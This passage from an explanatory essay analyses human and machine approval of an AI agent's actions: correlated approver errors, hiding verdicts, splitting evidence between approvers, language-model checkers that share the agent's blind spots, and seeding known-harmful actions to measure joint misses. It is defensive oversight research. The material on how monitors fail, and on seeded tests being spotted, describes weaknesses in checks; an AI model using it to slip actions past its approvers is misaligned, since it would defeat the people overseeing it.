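| Marks shown (last quarter only) | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |

In both experiments, pairs found many more targets than people working alone. Partial eta squared was 0.57 when the marks were hidden and 0.33 when they were visible, and researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large. With hidden marks, the partners' misses were also nearly independent. Based on how many targets each partner found, two fully independent people would have found 73% between them. The pairs found 71%, which puts phi at about 0.07. But the targets were letters scattered in random noise, with nothing like the name "bookings_old" to mislead both partners.

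Visible marks did less harm than in 2022. Second checkers spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first checkers spent 8.9, but second checkers didn't differ significantly from people working alone in either time or targets found. Cymek concludes that neither method was clearly better. The result for visible marks is the weaker of the two, because the second checkers had worked after the script, not after the person whose results Cymek later combined with theirs. A real partner who found fewer than half of the targets might have made them more careful.

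Cymek suggests that workload may explain the difference between the 2022 and 2024 results, though the experiments also differed in other ways. An engineer who approves requests between other jobs is more like the busy participants in the 2022 experiment. In a Dutch breast screening study that Cymek cites, hiding the first radiologist's result from the second slightly increased both the number of cancers detected and the number of false alarms. These results suggest a modest benefit for approvers, probably larger for busy ones.

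In sequential approval, the second person can tell from receiving a request that the first accepted it, even if the screen doesn't show the verdict. To hide the verdict, the software must also send the second person the requests the first rejected. In the first section's example, the first approver rejects 288 of 10,000 requests, so this adds about 3% to the second person's workload. It also makes harmful requests nearly ten times as common among those the second person sees, which should reduce misses.

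One possible advantage of openness is that first checkers spend longer on each image. Those who knew that a partner would see their marks spent 8.9 seconds per image, compared with 7.6 seconds for people working alone, although this difference could be due to chance (p = .07). An organisation could try to keep this benefit by telling approvers that someone will compare their verdicts afterwards.

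### When approvers should talk

Hiding approvers' verdicts from each other is pointless if they discuss the request before deciding. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 198 people worked in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked separately were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Since everybody worked in a pair, the experiment didn't measure how much either arrangement improves on one person checking alone.

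Working jointly can also create errors. Ireland's Railway Accident Investigation Unit (RAIU) investigated a signalling incident in March 2024 at a workstation that required two operators. According to RAIU's *Recommendation*, the two signalmen had to carry out a single protective task together, which needed close coordination and "introduced the potential for error".

Pairs who talk to each other often do better than one person, but the talking may not be the reason. Brennan and Enns (2014) point out in *When two heads are better than one* that a team can also outperform an individual simply because two independent responses give it two chances.

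Approvers who never talk can't combine their doubts, so two people with mild doubts will both vote yes. A rating scale avoids much of this problem. Each approver privately rates how dangerous the request looks, and the software blocks the action if the average rating is too high. In the bell-curve model with rho at 0.5, two approvers with a veto each let through 3.2% of harmful actions. Averaging their ratings would reduce this to about 2.0% while blocking the same number of acceptable actions. Approvers would need to use the scale in similar ways, and the company would need to choose the threshold carefully.

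It makes most sense for approvers to talk after both have recorded a verdict, and only if they disagree or both report doubts. One of them may know something that the other doesn't, such as what the accountants do in March. But a persuasive colleague may also talk someone out of a correct rejection. In the running cost example, letting every disputed action run would save at most $7,800 of work but cost about $270,000. Discussion therefore loses money if it releases more than about 3% of the disputed harmful actions, even before counting anyone's time. A company could require a new fact, such as a tested backup, before anyone withdraws a rejection.

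During a safety review at a British nuclear site, Watson and Sides found that people checking a more senior colleague's work might not raise concerns. Having the junior approver speak first is an easy precaution, and it may also help quiet people like the student whose good judgment Sorkin's groups ignored.

### Different evidence and different questions

Two approvers who judge an action separately can still make the same mistake if they read the same misleading screen. One remedy is to give them different things to review. One approver reads the user's request and the agent's plan, and asks whether the plan does what the user wanted. The other inspects the raw command and its predicted effects, and asks what the company would lose if the action ran.

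In the case of "bookings_old", a list of everyone who has opened the database in the past two years would show that the accountants open it every March. An approver with this list could see that the database is still in use without having better judgment than the approver who reads the plan.

The same idea applies to Citibank's payment. Someone who saw only the amount about to leave the bank, and knew that the lenders were due $7.8 million, would have had a good chance of stopping it, even without knowing anything about the software.

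The second source of evidence has to be separate from the agent. If the agent writes both the plan and the description of its effects, any mistake it makes about what the database contains will appear in both. A log kept by the database, or a trial run on a copy, is less likely to repeat the mistake. Either can have faults too, and a trial run won't reveal that the accountants want the records.

The wording of the question also affects how well people answer it. In the rail simulation, McMullan and colleagues found that participants were more accurate on matching tasks than on tasks that required analysis. A company might therefore ask the second approver whether the database appears on the finance department's list of records to keep, instead of whether the deletion seems safe. In the study that ISMP cites, nurses likewise caught many more wrong-patient errors when the checklist told them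 exactly what to verify. But neither experiment gave two approvers of an agent's actions different evidence, and no known experiment has.

Dividing the work completely would often be a mistake, because nobody would repeat anybody else's check. Suppose every harmful action is visible either in the plan or in the effects, never both, and each of two approvers looks only at their own half. The pair then misses whatever the responsible person misses. In the running example, 3.25% of harmful actions get past two people who read the same screen. A complete split does better only if concentrating on one half reduces each person's miss rate for that half from 10% to below 3.25%.

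In a partial split, both approvers can see all the evidence, but each starts with a different part, has to answer a specific question about it, and may block the action for any reason. Separate questions may also discourage loafing, because people try harder when their contribution doesn't duplicate a colleague's. The main drawbacks are that the split requires software to predict the action's effects and that approvers need time to read the predictions. For some actions, such as sending an email, software can usefully preview only the message and the list of recipients.

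### People with different weaknesses

*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory of redundant software to programs built with two different development methods. An input that is hard for one method can be easy for the other.

For approvers, let $\theta_A(x)$ be the share of database engineers who would miss harmful action *x*, and $\theta_B(x)$ the share of accountants who would. If one engineer and one accountant judge separately, the chance that both miss a harmful action is

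$$\overline{\theta_A\theta_B}=m_A m_B+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average miss rates of the two professions. Eckhardt and Lee's formula has a variance in place of the covariance. A variance can't be negative, but a covariance can. If engineers tend to struggle with the actions that accountants find easy, and the other way round, the pair misses fewer harmful actions than two fully independent approvers would.

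Suppose half of all harmful actions do technical damage and half destroy records that somebody needs. These invented miss rates show the effect:

| | Technical damage | Lost records | All harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| One accountant | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Two engineers | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| An engineer and an accountant | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

If two approvers' errors were independent, both would miss 1% of harmful actions. Two engineers together miss more than that, while an engineer and an accountant miss less because their errors are slightly negatively correlated (phi of about −0.07). The mixed pair can do better than two engineers even if the accountant is a much weaker judge overall. If accountants missed 60% of technical damage, they would miss 31% of all harmful actions, but the mixed pair would miss only 0.78%, less than half as many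 as two engineers.

A mixed pair of one engineer and one accountant is never worse than the average of a pair of engineers and a pair of accountants, since the average of $(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2$ can't be negative. It can be worse than the better of those two pairs, such as when accountants miss everything that engineers miss and more. An organisation therefore needs to know what its approvers find hard, and job titles are only a rough guide. Knight and Leveson's student programmers made the same mistakes even though they came from two universities.

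Evidence about people comes mostly from face matching. Researchers often measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a person rates a random pair of photographs of the same individual as more alike than a random pair showing two different individuals. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Individual differences in fusing the face identification decisions of humans and machines* compares ways of pairing people whose ratings a computer then averages. The best possible set of pairings reached an AUC of 0.97, while random pairings averaged 0.94. Averaging helped less the more the partners differed in ability, and when the gap was wide, using only the better partner's rating was often better.

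Low skill also limits how much adding people helps. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested 184 people on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. Forensic reviewers, who are trained to make quick comparisons, had a median AUC of 0.87 alone and 0.93 in pairs. Ten untrained students together managed 0.88, less than the 0.93 of a single forensic examiner, a specialist who makes slower and more rigorous comparisons. The EU's two-person rule for face-recognition matches should therefore reduce mistakes if both people are competent.

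*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* finds that people can reach equal accuracy in different ways. Forensic examiners are slow, careful and neutral. Super-recognisers, who have exceptional natural ability, are fast and confident and lean towards saying that two photographs show the same person. These differences might make the two groups good partners, but the lean towards "same" is a difference in criterion, which doesn't by itself mean that they find different faces hard.

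Pairing an engineer with an accountant has drawbacks. Suitable partners are scarce and may be slow to answer, and someone working outside their field will probably wrongly reject more actions. A company could restrict this kind of pairing to deletions of old data, where the accountants are likely to know something that the engineers don't.

### Pairing a person with a machine

Phillips and colleagues also tested four face-recognition algorithms on the same photographs. They averaged each algorithm's score with one examiner's rating and compared the result with the average of two examiners' ratings. Examiners working alone had a median AUC of 0.93.

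| Algorithm, by year | AUC alone | Averaged with one examiner |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.68 | No better than the examiner alone |
| 2016 | 0.76 | About as good as two examiners |
| 2017, weaker version | 0.85 | About as good as two examiners |
| 2017, stronger version | 0.96 | Median of 1.0, better than two examiners |

Adding the strongest algorithm helped significantly more than adding a second examiner (p < .000001). The 2016 result may be more informative for approvers, though. That algorithm was much less accurate than a typical examiner, but adding it helped about as much as adding a second examiner, presumably because it made different mistakes. NIST, whose researchers led the study, says the gain shows that people and algorithms use different strategies but doesn't explain how the strategies differ.

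The test used only twenty pairs of photographs, and a median of 1.0 leaves no room to measure further improvement. A computer did the averaging, so no examiner saw an algorithm's score. Examiners who saw one might have deferred to it. NIST also notes the study did not test the combination in real casework.

Many companies would use a language model as the machine check, but the agent is usually built on a language model too, and such models make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

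Using a checker model from a different company doesn't ensure that its errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer resemble each other most. But it also finds that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have announced no connection between the models. Accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds the same trend after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. So newer models won't necessarily be more independent checkers than older ones.

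Estimates of the correlation between errors vary widely. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judge other systems' output and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, which matches the formula for the effective number of approvers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Part of the 0.77 may come from the nature of forecasting, since two sensible forecasters who both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, whichever way it lands.

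Some apparent errors may also be faults in the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of an automated judge of a different kind. But it lists disagreement between the human raters among the possible causes, along with a tendency to read instructions literally.

Even a correlation of 0.21 would matter for a company that uses one model to check another. Suppose an agent fails to recognise 10% of harmful actions and so proposes them, and a checking model would also miss 10% in a general test. If the correlation (phi) between their errors is 0.21, the checker misses 29% of the harmful actions that the agent proposes. If it is 0.5, the checker misses 55%. The agent has in effect already filtered out the cases that are easy for language models, so a checker's score on a general test overstates how well it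 will do this job.

None of these studies measured how often a language model and a human approver miss the same action, which determines the model's value as a second approver. A model might well detect a flaw in a long script that tires people out, but accept "bookings_old" for the same reasons they do. An ordinary program that blocks the deletion of any database without a tested backup doesn't read the agent's explanation, so a plausible explanation can't mislead it. But it will also block some harmless deletions, and it can enforce only the rules that someone has thought to write.

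### Measuring the overlap with seeded actions

A company can find out how often both approvers miss a harmful action by placing *seeded actions*, which are known to be harmful, among the real requests. Verdicts on the real requests don't reveal this. Cymek describes a similar practice in airport security, where scanners insert fake threats into images of real bags to help screeners find the rare real threats.

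Suppose a company seeds 400 harmful actions over several months and both approvers review all of them separately, with these results:

| | Second approver catches | Second approver misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approver catches | 333 | 27 | 360 |
| First approver misses | 27 | 13 | 40 |
| Total | 360 | 40 | 400 |

Each approver misses 10%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 4 of the 400. They both miss 13, so the joint miss rate is 3.25%, and phi is

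$$\varphi=\frac{0.0325-0.1\times0.1}{0.1\times0.9}=0.25$$

Judging only by the approvers' disagreements would make shared misses look much rarer than they are. Ecologists estimate how many animals two observers both missed from how much their sightings overlap. By that method, both approvers missed about 2 actions (27 × 27 / 333). That is well below the true number, 13, because the method assumes that the approvers' errors are independent.

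Even with a sample of 400, the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9% to 5.5% for the joint miss rate and from about 0.11 to 0.39 for phi. The second approver caught 27 of the first one's 40 misses, or 67.5%, with an interval of roughly 52% to 80%. In the running cost example, a second approver was worth the money if they caught more than 39% of the first one's misses. The whole interval is above that threshold, so the test is large enough to show that the second approver is worth adding, though it is too small to determine whether phi is nearer to 0.15 or 0.35.

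At these miss rates, the margin of error for phi is about 2.84 divided by the square root of the number of seeded actions. Estimating phi to within 0.1 takes about 800 seeded actions, and estimating it to within 0.05 takes about 3,200. Phi is harder to estimate for better approvers because there are fewer misses to count. If each approver missed 1% of the seeded actions and phi were 0.12, estimating it to within 0.1 would take about 4,000.

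At $7.50 a review, having two approvers review 400 seeded actions costs $6,000, or 80 hours of their time. That is affordable when a second approver saves a net $56,000 over 10,000 actions, but testing with 3,200 seeded actions would cost $48,000, most of the saving. A company should decide beforehand what it would do at different values of phi, and stop testing once the results are clear enough to choose.

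The software must block seeded actions even if everyone approves them, and approvers must not be able to see the marker that identifies an action as seeded. Seeded actions also have to look like real requests. If they come at odd hours or name databases that don't exist, approvers will learn to spot them and the measured miss rate will be too low.

Choosing which harmful actions to seed is harder, because whoever writes them can only include dangers they have thought of. An engineer who believes that idle databases are safe to delete will never seed the deletion of "bookings_old". Past incidents, mistakes found in audits, and suggestions from people outside the team would widen the range of dangers. The proportion of hard cases also matters, because too many will exaggerate both the miss rate and the number of joint misses.

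The list of joint misses may be more useful than phi. In the earlier mix of easy and hard requests, 400 seeded actions would include 40 hard ones, and those 40 would account for about 12 of the 13 joint misses. Someone who read the 13 would probably notice what they had in common, and could then change the screen or bring in an approver who knows that kind of request. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share. They found that the best way to combine votes depends on whether most judges share an error or only a few do.

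A company can also test whether the second approver is copying the first. The software could show the first approver's verdict for a random half of the seeded actions and hide it for the rest. Suppose the second approver copies half of the first one's approvals when they are visible, and otherwise judges independently. Then about 11 of the 200 actions with a visible verdict would get past both approvers, compared with about 2 of the 200 with a hidden one. If the numbers are similar in both halves, hiding verdicts probably won't help much, and the company should look instead at the evidence on the screen.

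Once the company knows who missed what, it can give approvers individual feedback. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, expecting such feedback kept people's effort up. But approvers will remember the actions they hear about, so the next test will need new actions.
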